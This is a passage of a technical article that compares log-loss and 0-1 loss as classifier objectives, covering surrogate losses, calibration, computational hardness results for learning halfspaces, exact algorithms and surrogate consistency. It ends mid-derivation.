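# Log-loss and 0-1 loss as objectives for classifiers

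## What do the 0-1 loss and the log-loss measure?

A classifier assigns an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. A loss function gives each prediction a number, with lower numbers for better predictions. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over many cases is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Log-loss applies to classifiers that output probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, and is often called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

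Researchers commonly compare classifiers on the 0-1 loss but train them on log-loss. İrsoy (2019), in *On Expected Accuracy*, calls this an "established mismatch" and asks why nobody simply optimises accuracy. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge use the error rate as the loss for evaluation and cross-entropy as the loss for training, with the advice to "cross our fingers and hope to do well in evaluation".

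Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that people who train classifiers watch the error rate on test data and often keep training while the test log-loss rises. People who train large language models watch the test log-loss and stop before it turns upward. Log-loss is closer to being their target loss, the one they care about in the end, whereas for people who build image classifiers it is usually a surrogate loss, which stands in for the target during training.

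### Scores, probabilities and risk

Most of the theory concerns two labels, +1 and −1. Each case is a pair, an input x and a label y, drawn from an unknown distribution. The same input can have different labels. For example, two patients may have identical records even though only one has the disease. The true conditional probability η(x) is the chance that y = +1 given the input x.

A classifier typically computes a real-valued score g(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the label times the score, m = y·g(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the score's distance from zero, where the prediction flips. A probabilistic classifier also turns the score into a predicted probability q(x), its estimate of η(x). Below, p is the probability the classifier gives to the label that occurred, so p = q(x) if y = +1 and p = 1 −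 q(x) if y = −1.

The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution that produces the data. Nobody can compute it without knowing that distribution, so training minimises the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample. The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at every input, has the lowest possible risk under the 0-1 loss. Where η(x) = 0.7, even this classifier is wrong 30% of the time, because it always predicts +1.

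Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor could reach. A classifier that predicts −1 at the input with η(x) = 0.7 errs there 70% of the time, while the best prediction errs 30% of the time, so its excess risk there is 0.4. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) shows that, in general, each input where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier adds |2η(x) − 1| to the excess risk, weighted by how often the input occurs. The value of |2η(x) − 1| ranges from 0, when both labels are equally likely, to 1, when the label is certain.

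A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability q, a fraction q are positive. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the predicted label, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration does not imply a low error rate. If half of all cases are positive, a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

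### Five losses as functions of the margin

With two labels, the 0-1 loss and its usual surrogates are all functions of the margin m. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), sets out the theory of such losses. The choices have changed little since then, and *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists cross-entropy, hinge, squared and exponential loss as common training losses. The table gives the value of each loss for a badly wrong prediction (m = −2), a narrowly right one (m = 0.5) and a comfortably right one (m = 3).

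| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0.5 | m = 3 | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m < 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | evaluation |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | support vector machine |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.05 | AdaBoost |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.05 | logistic regression |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 9 | 0.25 | 4 | least squares |

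(Authors differ on a margin of exactly zero. Bartlett and colleagues count it as an error and Bach does not.)

The 0-1 loss depends only on the sign of the margin m, so a barely correct prediction has the same loss as one with a large margin. The hinge loss falls until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. The exponential and logistic losses never reach zero, and they differ greatly on bad mistakes. At m = −10 the logistic loss is about 10 and the exponential loss about 22,000, so a single mislabelled case can dominate training with the exponential loss. The squared loss rises again once the margin passes 1, so a correct prediction with m = 3 has a higher loss than a wrong one with m = −0.5.

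All four surrogates are convex, so a straight line between two points on the curve never lies below the curve. If the score is linear in the classifier's parameters, the empirical risk is also convex, and standard methods can find its minimum. The 0-1 loss is a step function, and minimising its average is computationally intractable for many classes of classifier.

The logistic loss is log-loss written in terms of the score. The link is the logistic function σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), which squeezes any real number into the range from 0 to 1. Let the model's probability for the label +1 be σ(g(x)). Its probability for −1 is then 1 − σ(g(x)), which equals σ(−g(x)). Whichever label occurs, the probability given to it is therefore p = σ(m), and

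−log p = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

With two labels, the probability p of the true label determines the margin, m = log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.9 gives a margin of about 2.2, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. With more than two labels, there is one score per label. Softmax, the usual way to turn these scores into probabilities, exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The log-loss is still −log p.

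The name "negative log-likelihood" comes from statistics. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the whole set of observed labels. For independent cases, this is the product of the individual values of p. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so minimising average log-loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

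### Drawing the label at random

With two labels, the 0-1 loss depends only on whether p is above or below one half. İrsoy studies a smoother variant, the sampled 0-1 loss, which is the expected 0-1 loss of a classifier that draws a label at random from its own probabilities instead of predicting the most probable one. Such a classifier is right with probability p, so its sampled 0-1 loss is 1 − p.

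Language models usually produce answers by drawing at random. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model generates an answer, a checker marks it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training raises the average mark. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the probability p of a correct answer the pass rate. The expected mark on a problem is p, so maximising it means minimising 1 − p.

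| Probability p of the true label | Sampled 0-1 loss, 1 − p | Log-loss, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.605 |

For a confident and correct prediction the two are nearly equal. They separate as p falls, because the sampled 0-1 loss can never exceed 1 while log-loss grows without limit and is infinite at p = 0. A power series makes the relation exact:

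−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, its log-loss is −ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ⋯. The first term is the sampled 0-1 loss. In the later terms, (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent draws from the classifier are all wrong. The first term makes up about 95% of the log-loss at p = 0.9 but only about 21% at p = 0.01, where most of the loss comes from the terms for repeated errors.

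The difference matters for training because it determines which improvements lower the loss most. Raising p by a small amount always lowers the sampled 0-1 loss by that amount. It lowers log-loss by about 1/p times as much, a factor of 1.1 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.01. İrsoy compares a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 with a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The sampled 0-1 loss falls by 0.1 in both cases, whereas log-loss falls by 0.69 in the first and 0.20 in the second. With two labels, only the rise from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the prediction.

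İrsoy sees the extra weight that log-loss puts on hard examples as a possible argument against it, because the effort spent on hopeless examples might be better spent getting borderline ones right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead treats this extra weight as an advantage that ordinary right-or-wrong training lacks. The two discuss different kinds of data. İrsoy has mislabelled examples in mind, where a low p may mean that the label is wrong. On a mathematics problem with a reliable checker, a low p means that the model has not yet learned to solve it.

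### Three models on ten cases

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Three models assign probabilities to two possible labels for each of the same ten cases, and each model predicts the label with the higher probability. A prediction is wrong when the model assigned the true label a probability below 0.5.

| Model | Probability given to the true label | Error rate | Sampled 0-1 loss | Log-loss |
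|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on nine cases, 0.4 on one | 10% | 0.420 | 0.551 |
| B | 0.95 on eight cases, 0.4 on two | 20% | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| C | 0.99 on nine cases, 0.001 on one | 10% | 0.109 | 0.700 |

For model A the log-loss is (9 × 0.511 + 0.916)/10 = 0.551, and the same calculation gives the other rows. Model B makes twice as many mistakes as A or C but has by far the lowest log-loss. Models A and C have the same error rate, but C has the highest log-loss of the three, higher even than the 0.693 of a model that outputs 0.5 for every case. The sampled 0-1 loss gives a third order, with C first and A last.

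Model A's log-loss is higher than it needs to be because the model is underconfident. It gives its predicted label a probability of 0.6 every time but is right nine times out of ten. Using 0.9 instead would lower its average log-loss to 0.325 without changing any of its predictions. One case, where model C gave the true label a probability of 0.001, contributes 6.91 of that model's total log-loss of 7.00. Raising that probability to 0.01 would cut model C's average log-loss to 0.470, below model A's actual average, again without changing any predictions.

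Which model is best depends on how its output is used. If a machine acts on the predicted label and every mistake is equally bad, A and C are tied and B is worse. Suppose instead that a person reviews every case where the model's confidence is below 0.9. Model B's two mistakes are the two cases where its confidence was only 0.6, so the reviewer sees both. Model C made its one mistake with a confidence of 0.999, so the reviewer doesn't see it. The reviewer has to check all ten of model A's cases, so model A saves no work.

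The two losses can disagree only to a limited extent, because a wrong prediction means that the true label received a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore adds at least log 2, or 0.693, to the total log-loss, so the error rate can't exceed the average log-loss divided by 0.693. For model B this upper bound is 32%, and the actual error rate is 20%. For model A the bound is 80%, and for model C it is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. A log-loss close to zero forces the error rate close to zero, but at the values that real classifiers reach on hard problems, the bound is loose enough for the two losses to rank classifiers differently.

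In practice, one loss can improve while the other gets worse. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and tracked both losses on test images. Late in training, the test log-loss got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Someone choosing among saved versions of that network would have picked a different one depending on which loss they used.

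### Three reasons to train on log-loss

People who want a low error rate can give three reasons for training on log-loss. One is that log-loss is practical to minimise. It changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas the 0-1 loss stays flat until a prediction flips, which leaves gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting parameters in small downhill steps) with no slope to follow.

They also expect a low log-loss to bring a low error rate. Models A and B show that the classifier with the lower log-loss doesn't always have the lower error rate, so a guarantee can only cover a narrower case, such as classifiers whose log-loss is close to the lowest achievable.

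The remaining reason is that log-loss yields probabilities people can use. Its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true conditional probabilities, and İrsoy notes that with enough data the predictions should converge to them, which does not hold for the sampled 0-1 loss. But the network of Guo and colleagues was also trained on log-loss, and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

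## Why is the 0-1 loss hard to minimise directly?

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise directly for two separate reasons. First, it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A smoother loss of nearly the same shape fixes this. Second, when the model cannot classify every case correctly, training has to find which cases to get wrong, and the number of possible choices grows extremely fast with the number of cases. Smoothing does not remove this combinatorial difficulty.

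Most of the theory concerns halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that predict +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. A halfspace's score for an input x is g(x) = w·x − c, where w holds one weight for each of the D input features and c is a threshold. We write OPT for the lowest error rate that any halfspace achieves on the data.

### What smoothing repairs

The number of errors changes only when the boundary crosses a data point, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, as He and Little (2023) note in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. The usual repair replaces the step with a sigmoid curve,

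s(m) = 1/(1 + exp(k·m)),

where m is the margin and k sets the steepness. The curve is close to 1 for a badly wrong prediction, one half at the boundary and close to 0 for a comfortably right prediction. With k = 1 it is exactly the sampled 0-1 loss, 1 − p. The ramp loss uses straight lines instead. In one common form it is 1 for negative margins, falls steadily to 0 at m = 1 and stays there.

The sigmoid and the ramp both have a gradient, but mainly near the boundary. At m = −2, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.1 when k = 1 and about 0.00000002 when k = 10. So a sigmoid steep enough to track the 0-1 loss closely is again almost flat for points that the classifier gets badly wrong, and the ramp is completely flat there.

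The 0-1 loss is not convex, and neither is any loss that stays close to it. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangents. Where a loss falls as the margin grows, its tangent rises without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so a convex loss must also grow without limit on bad mistakes. The 0-1 loss never exceeds 1, so no convex loss can stay close to it. The average of a non-convex loss over the data can have many local minima, where no small change of the weights lowers the average although a better setting exists elsewhere.

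Seven points on a line are enough to give the 0-1 loss a local minimum that is not global. An example is a classifier that predicts +1 to the right of a threshold t, with points at 1, 2, …, 7 labelled −, +, +, −, −, −, +.

| Threshold t | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The best threshold is t = 6.5, which gives two errors. Suppose we replace each error with a sigmoid of the margin, using x − t as the score and k as the steepness. With k = 10, the total closely follows the error count and has a local minimum at t = 1.5 and a lower one at t = 6.5. Gradient descent starting from t = 1 settles in the first minimum, with three errors, because it would have to pass through thresholds with five errors to reach the second. A gentler sigmoid with k = 1 still leaves two minima, and it moves the lower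 one to about t = 7.5, where the classifier also makes three errors.

### Why forced errors change the problem

With a single feature, a computer can simply try every threshold. With many features there is still one easy case, which is separable data, where some halfspace classifies every point correctly. Finding it means finding weights w and a threshold c with

yᵢ(w·xᵢ − c) ≥ 1 for every point i.

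Each condition is a linear inequality in w and c, so linear programming finds a solution in a reasonable time. The perceptron, a simpler algorithm from the 1950s, goes through the points one by one. Whenever it misclassifies one, it adds that point's features, multiplied by the label, to the weights. On separable data it stops after a finite number of corrections.

If no halfspace fits all the points, the inequalities can't all hold, so the learner has to misclassify some points. For 1,000 points and 50 errors, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of misclassified points. Most of these sets are irrelevant because no flat boundary produces them. He and Little cite Cover's 1965 theorem, which counts the ways a flat boundary can split points in general position (no three on a line in two dimensions, and so on). For 1,000 points, there are 999,002 ways with two features and about 5 × 10²³ with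 ten.

The obstacle is computation, so more data would not help. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) recall that a number of examples proportional to D/ε² is enough to get within ε of OPT if computing time is unlimited.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Whether any NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm is the open P versus NP question, and most researchers expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP).

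Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017) trace the history of the halfspace problem in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*. Johnson and Preparata showed in 1978 that finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard. This means that no efficient algorithm can always find the exact optimum unless P = NP, but one might still always come close. Later results slowly tightened the limit on how close. The best of these before 2006, by Bshouty and Burroughs, showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 84/85 (about 98.8%) of the best halfspace's accuracy.

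Suppose some halfspace classifies 99% of the points correctly. In 2006, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, and, independently, Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that it is still NP-hard to find one that classifies 51% correctly. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any number below 100% and 51% by any number above 50%. The result cannot be improved much, because drawing any boundary and choosing the better of its two orientations gets at least half the points right.

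Feldman and colleagues first proved that it can be NP-hard to find a solution that satisfies even a small fraction of the equations in a linear system, even when some solution satisfies nearly all of them. They then converted the equations into labelled points, so that a halfspace with better-than-chance accuracy could be used to find a good solution. Guruswami and Raghavendra's version of the result holds even when every feature is binary.

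*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) showed that the problem stays NP-hard even when a simpler rule, called a monomial, is right on nearly all the points. A monomial only checks whether certain yes-or-no conditions all hold.

All these theorems restrict what the learner may output. A learner that fails to find a good halfspace might still find some other good predictor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by showing that beating chance remains NP-hard even when the learner may output a curved boundary given by a polynomial of any fixed degree.

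### When the learner may output anything

Extending NP-hardness to arbitrary predictors seems out of reach for now. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, who showed that such a proof would require a major advance in complexity theory. Researchers have therefore relied on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, relied on XOR formulas. An XOR formula is a list of constraints, each of which fixes whether an odd or an even number of K chosen variables is true. In a long random formula, no assignment of truth values satisfies much more than half the constraints. Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can tell such formulas from ones in which some assignment satisfies nearly all constraints. (If an assignment satisfies every constraint, ordinary elimination finds it, so the difficulty again comes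 from the exceptions.)

The proof turns a formula into labelled points. If the formula has a nearly satisfying assignment, a good halfspace exists. If the formula is random, the labels are effectively random too, and no predictor can do better than chance on new points. An efficient learner that beat chance whenever a good halfspace existed could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, whatever form its predictor took. So no efficient learner can guarantee an error rate even slightly below one half, however small a constant OPT is. The best algorithms Daniely knew of beat chance only when OPT was below roughly (log D)/D, which is 0.7% for 1,000 features.

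Daniely extended the theorem to the case where most points lie well away from the good boundary, so the problem remains hard even then. For statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of limited precision, the proof needs no unproved assumption. Most known learning algorithms have a statistical-query version.

For other learners, the result depends on the assumption about random formulas, and assumptions of this type can turn out to be false. In earlier work, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz relied on a broader assumption, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later.

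Tiegel (2023) derives the result from a more credible assumption in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and approximating its shortest vectors appears to be very hard. Tiegel assumes only that no fast algorithm can do this for every lattice. This is weaker than assuming hardness on random instances, and much of modern cryptography already relies on it.

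The proof uses a problem called Learning With Errors. The solver receives many random vectors of integers modulo a number q, each paired with another number. The solver must tell whether the paired numbers are purely random or are the inner products of the vectors with a single secret vector, plus a little noise.

Tiegel used a continuous version of this problem to build a dataset that looks like Gaussian noise with random labels. Along one secret direction, however, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers whose labels alternate. Someone who knew the direction could separate the layers with a polynomial. If every product of the original features is added as a feature, that polynomial defines a halfspace with an error rate close to zero. A learner that did better than chance on this data, using any kind of predictor, would have detected the layers and so solved a lattice problem that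 cryptographers believe is hard.

### When the inputs are Gaussian

Tiegel's layers are an artificial arrangement of inputs, and the task is easier when the inputs look more ordinary. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave an algorithm that gets within any constant ε of OPT in polynomial time when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, however the labels arise. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and predicts its sign. For Gaussian inputs, the time bound is D raised to a power proportional to 1/ε². Since 1/ε² is already 100 when ε = 0.1, the algorithm is of little use for small ε, even though it is efficient by the formal definition.

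*Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) gave the first evidence that the exponent must grow as ε shrinks. It showed that the growth is at least like log(1/ε), under an assumption about noisy parity functions. Diakonikolas and colleagues brought the lower bound close to the running time of the known algorithm. They assumed that Learning With Errors with a secret vector of length n takes more than 2 to the power nᵃ steps for every a < 1. Under this assumption, the exponent must grow almost like 1/ε², apart from a factor that depends on log D. It also implies that no efficient learner can guarantee an error rate of OPT + 1/(log D)ᵇ for any b above one half.

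The hard cases have exactly Gaussian inputs, and only the labels contain structure. The labels alternate in stripes along a secret direction. A halfspace has only one boundary and cannot follow many stripes, so the best one is only slightly better than chance. A learner whose accuracy came close enough to that of the best halfspace could distinguish the stripes from random labels.

The obstacle for Gaussian inputs is much milder than the one for arbitrary inputs, where learning fails even though a nearly perfect halfspace exists. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs reach an error rate of C·OPT + ε, where C is a fixed constant and OPT is the error rate of the best halfspace. If the best halfspace is very good, an efficient learner can therefore find a fairly good predictor.

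*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, April 2026) proved the same limit for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The earlier proof did not cover this simplest case because it compared two parallel boundaries, at least one of which had to miss the origin. The new proof instead directly calculates how well the halfspace defined by the secret direction predicts the striped labels.

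| Result | Assumption | Learner's output | What no efficient learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Preparata | P ≠ NP | a halfspace | an error rate of exactly OPT |
| Feldman and colleagues; Guruswami and Raghavendra | P ≠ NP | a halfspace | beating chance by a fixed amount, even with OPT near zero |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | P ≠ NP | a boundary of fixed polynomial degree | the same |
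| Daniely | random XOR formulas are hard to refute | anything | beating chance noticeably, even with OPT near zero |
| Tiegel | lattice problems are hard in the worst case | anything | the same |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Learning With Errors is hard | anything | OPT + 1/(log D)ᵇ for b > 1/2, with Gaussian inputs |
| Huang and Juba | Learning With Errors is hard | a halfspace through the origin | the same, compared with the best such halfspace |

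### What changed in October and November 2026

The assumptions in the table matter more now that one of the best-known assumptions in complexity theory, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. A satisfiability problem asks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that solving such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its model, whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

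Many researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm could be much faster than those already known. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound of this kind now starts from a false premise. The bounds may still be true, but they need new proofs.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the NP-hardness results for halfspaces, which assume only P ≠ NP. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not establish P = NP. A running time can be less than exponential and still far more than polynomial. None of the other results in the table assumes the hypothesis either. The new algorithm has no practical effect on training classifiers. Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses,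 which is far more than any computer can store.

A month later, news came that Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that is much faster than earlier ones, as problem sizes grow, on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm also solves some structured versions of Learning With Errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), reports that Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices. The halfspace theorems use the unstructured version of Learning With Errors, so these results don't weaken the support for those theorems.

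CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and take slightly less than exponential time. Even an attack that fast on the unstructured version would not necessarily contradict Diakonikolas and colleagues' assumption. They only need to rule out algorithms whose running time has an exponent of n^c for some c < 1, and an exponent such as n/log n grows faster than any such power.

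### Exact algorithms for small problems

In all the NP-hardness results, the number of features grows with the problem. If it is small and fixed, an exact search is possible. An algorithm by He and Little always finds the halfspace with the fewest errors. The best boundary can be shifted and tilted, without crossing any point, until it touches D of them. The other points keep their predictions, and a final small move can put each of the D touching points on its correct side. The algorithm therefore only needs to try boundaries that pass through D of the N points. For each boundary, it counts the errors in one pass over the data and gets the count for the opposite orientation by subtraction.

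The running time for N points with D features grows like N to the power D + 1. For 1,000 points with two features, this is 1,000³ = 10⁹ steps, which take about a second at a billion steps per second. With ten features, it is 1,000¹¹ = 10³³ steps, which take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years at the same speed.

He and Little compared their algorithm with support vector machines, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis on six small datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the exact algorithm and for logistic regression, which minimises log-loss. For the training columns, they fitted the whole dataset. For the test columns, they repeatedly fitted four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth.

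| Dataset | Points | Features | Exact, training | Logistic, training | Exact, test | Logistic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 283 | 3 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| CA | 72 | 5 | 80.6 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| CR | 89 | 6 | 95.5 | 89.9 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| VP | 704 | 2 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| BT | 502 | 4 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| SP | 975 | 3 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

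On the training data, logistic regression fell 0.4 to 7 percentage points short of the optimum. The exact solution kept a smaller lead of 0.4 to 2.7 points on the test data. He and Little conclude that exact solutions need not overfit, that is, fit accidents of the training data that do not recur. The test results support this only weakly, because on five of the six datasets the lead over logistic regression is smaller than the standard deviation of the exact method's own test accuracy. Linear discriminant analysis did slightly better than the exact solution on HA, and the support vector machine did better on CR.

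For eight larger datasets, He and Little gave up the guarantee of an optimal solution. They ran the exact algorithm on small blocks of the data, discarded the blocks whose solutions made more errors, and repeated this until few enough points remained for an exact search. Even without the optimality guarantee, the resulting halfspaces had higher test accuracy than logistic regression on seven of the eight datasets. On a dataset of 51,433 points with three features, their accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 79.7% for logistic regression.

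Older exact methods use general search techniques such as branch and bound. This method tries allowing or forbidding an error on each point in turn, and abandons a partial set of choices once it cannot lead to a better solution than the best found so far. In the worst case it must examine exponentially many combinations. For 150 points with three features, He and Little put the worst case at 1.2 seconds for their own algorithm and about 317 years, extrapolated from smaller runs, for a branch-and-bound method by Nguyen and Sanner.

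Integer programming starts from the inequalities for separable data and adds a switch zᵢ, equal to 0 or 1, for each point:

minimise z₁ + … + z_N, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ − c) ≥ 1 − M·zᵢ,

where M is a large constant. Setting zᵢ = 1 in effect cancels the inequality for point i, so the sum counts the errors. If the switches may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an easy linear program, and with M large enough its solution minimises the total hinge loss. The requirement that each point count as either right or wrong is what makes the original problem hard. In He and Little's tests, a free solver called GLPK was faster than branch and bound on small datasets, but its running time was hard to predict and some runs did not finish within three hours.

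He and Little slightly overstate the difficulty when they write that the exponential dependence on the number of features is unlikely to disappear unless P = NP. NP-hardness excludes a polynomial running time, but a time such as N to the power √D would be neither polynomial nor exponential in D. Excluding such running times usually required the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is no longer available.

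### Worst cases and typical data

A worst-case theorem states that every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets. The datasets in the proofs are constructed to be hard, either by encoding equations as points or by hiding stripes along a secret direction. The theorems don't show how often similar datasets arise from medical records or photographs.

The difficulty also depends on how the label errors arise. In the theorems for arbitrary inputs, an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala showed in the 1990s that efficient algorithms get close to the best possible accuracy if every label is flipped at random with the same probability, below one half. An intermediate model, Massart noise, lets the flipping probability vary from input to input as long as it stays below some limit η. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) describe an efficient algorithm for this case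 with an error rate close to η. That can be far above OPT, because most inputs may have noise well below η.

Logistic regression came within a few points of the optimum on He and Little's six datasets, although the theorems allow a result no better than chance. Each of those datasets has at most six features. Nobody can routinely make the same comparison on a dataset with hundreds of features, because it requires computing OPT, which is the NP-hard problem itself.

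## What does minimising a surrogate loss guarantee about the error rate?

The error rate can't exceed the average log-loss divided by log 2, but this bound is weak when labels are noisy. Suppose η(x) = 0.7 at every input. The best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, but the lowest possible log-loss is 0.611, which only guarantees an error rate of at most 88%. The hinge risk is also an upper bound on the error rate, but its lowest possible value here is 0.6, twice the lowest error rate. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, point out that such a bound can't show that a classifier is optimal, even with unlimited data.

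Comparing excess risks is more useful. Tong Zhang proved guarantees of this kind for several convex losses in 2004, and Bartlett and colleagues extended them to every non-negative loss that depends only on the margin. If the classifier may be any function of the input, the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess hinge risk or the excess log-loss does. The excess error is at most the excess hinge risk, but it can be as large as the square root of twice the excess log-loss, so it may shrink more slowly under log-loss.

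### The risk at a single input

When the classifier may be any function, training can choose the score at each input separately, so the theory starts with one input. Let φ(m) be the surrogate loss at margin m. With probability η the label is +1 and the margin equals the score s. With probability 1 − η the label is −1 and the margin is −s. The expected loss at this input is the conditional risk,

C(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

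For η = 0.7, the conditional risk is lowest at s = 1 for the hinge loss, 0.85 for the logistic loss, 0.42 for the exponential loss and 0.4 for the squared loss. All four scores are positive, so minimising any of these losses leads to the prediction +1, the same as the Bayes classifier's.

A surrogate is consistent if the same holds for every η other than one half. This means that the infimum of the conditional risk over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign must be strictly higher than the infimum over all scores. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this condition on single inputs holds if and only if, for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose excess surrogate risk goes to zero also has excess error going to zero.

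A convex surrogate is consistent if and only if its derivative at margin zero exists and is negative. The slope of the conditional risk C(s) at s = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If η is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, the risk falls as the score increases from zero, and because the risk is convex, it cannot also fall as the score decreases from zero. Since only the slope at zero matters, the hinge loss meets this condition despite its kink at m = 1, and so does the squared loss, although it rises again beyond m = 1.

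Bartlett and colleagues also give a loss that looks reasonable and fails:

φ(m) = exp(−2m) if m ≤ 0, and exp(−m) if m > 0.

This loss is strictly convex, decreases everywhere and lies above the 0-1 loss, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. When η = 0.4, the right prediction is −1. Moving the score from zero to a small negative value −d raises the loss on positive labels by about 2d and lowers it on negative labels by about d, so the conditional risk changes by 0.4 × 2d − 0.6 × d = +0.2d. Moving to +d raises it by 0.8d. The minimum is therefore at zero, where the score favours neither label, and the same happens for every η from 1/3 to 2/3. A score of 0.001 gives the wrong prediction and an excess error of 0.2, yet its conditional risk is only 0.0008 above the minimum. As a positive score shrinks towards zero, this gap in risk vanishes but the excess error stays at 0.2.

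A surrogate can also be consistent without being convex. One example is the sampled 0-1 loss, 1 − p, whose conditional risk is η − (2η − 1)·σ(s). If η is above one half, this risk falls as the score s grows, so minimising it gives the score the correct sign.

### From one input to the error rate

Write θ for |2η − 1|, the excess error of a wrong prediction at an input, and ψ(θ) for the smallest excess surrogate risk that a wrong prediction there can have. For a consistent convex surrogate, the wrong scores with the lowest conditional risk are those next to zero, where the risk is φ(0). So

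ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*(η), with η = (1 + θ)/2,

where C*(η) is the lowest conditional risk over all scores.

Where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its excess error is θ and its excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(θ). Where it agrees, its excess error is zero, its excess surrogate risk is at least zero, and ψ(0) = 0. At every input, therefore,

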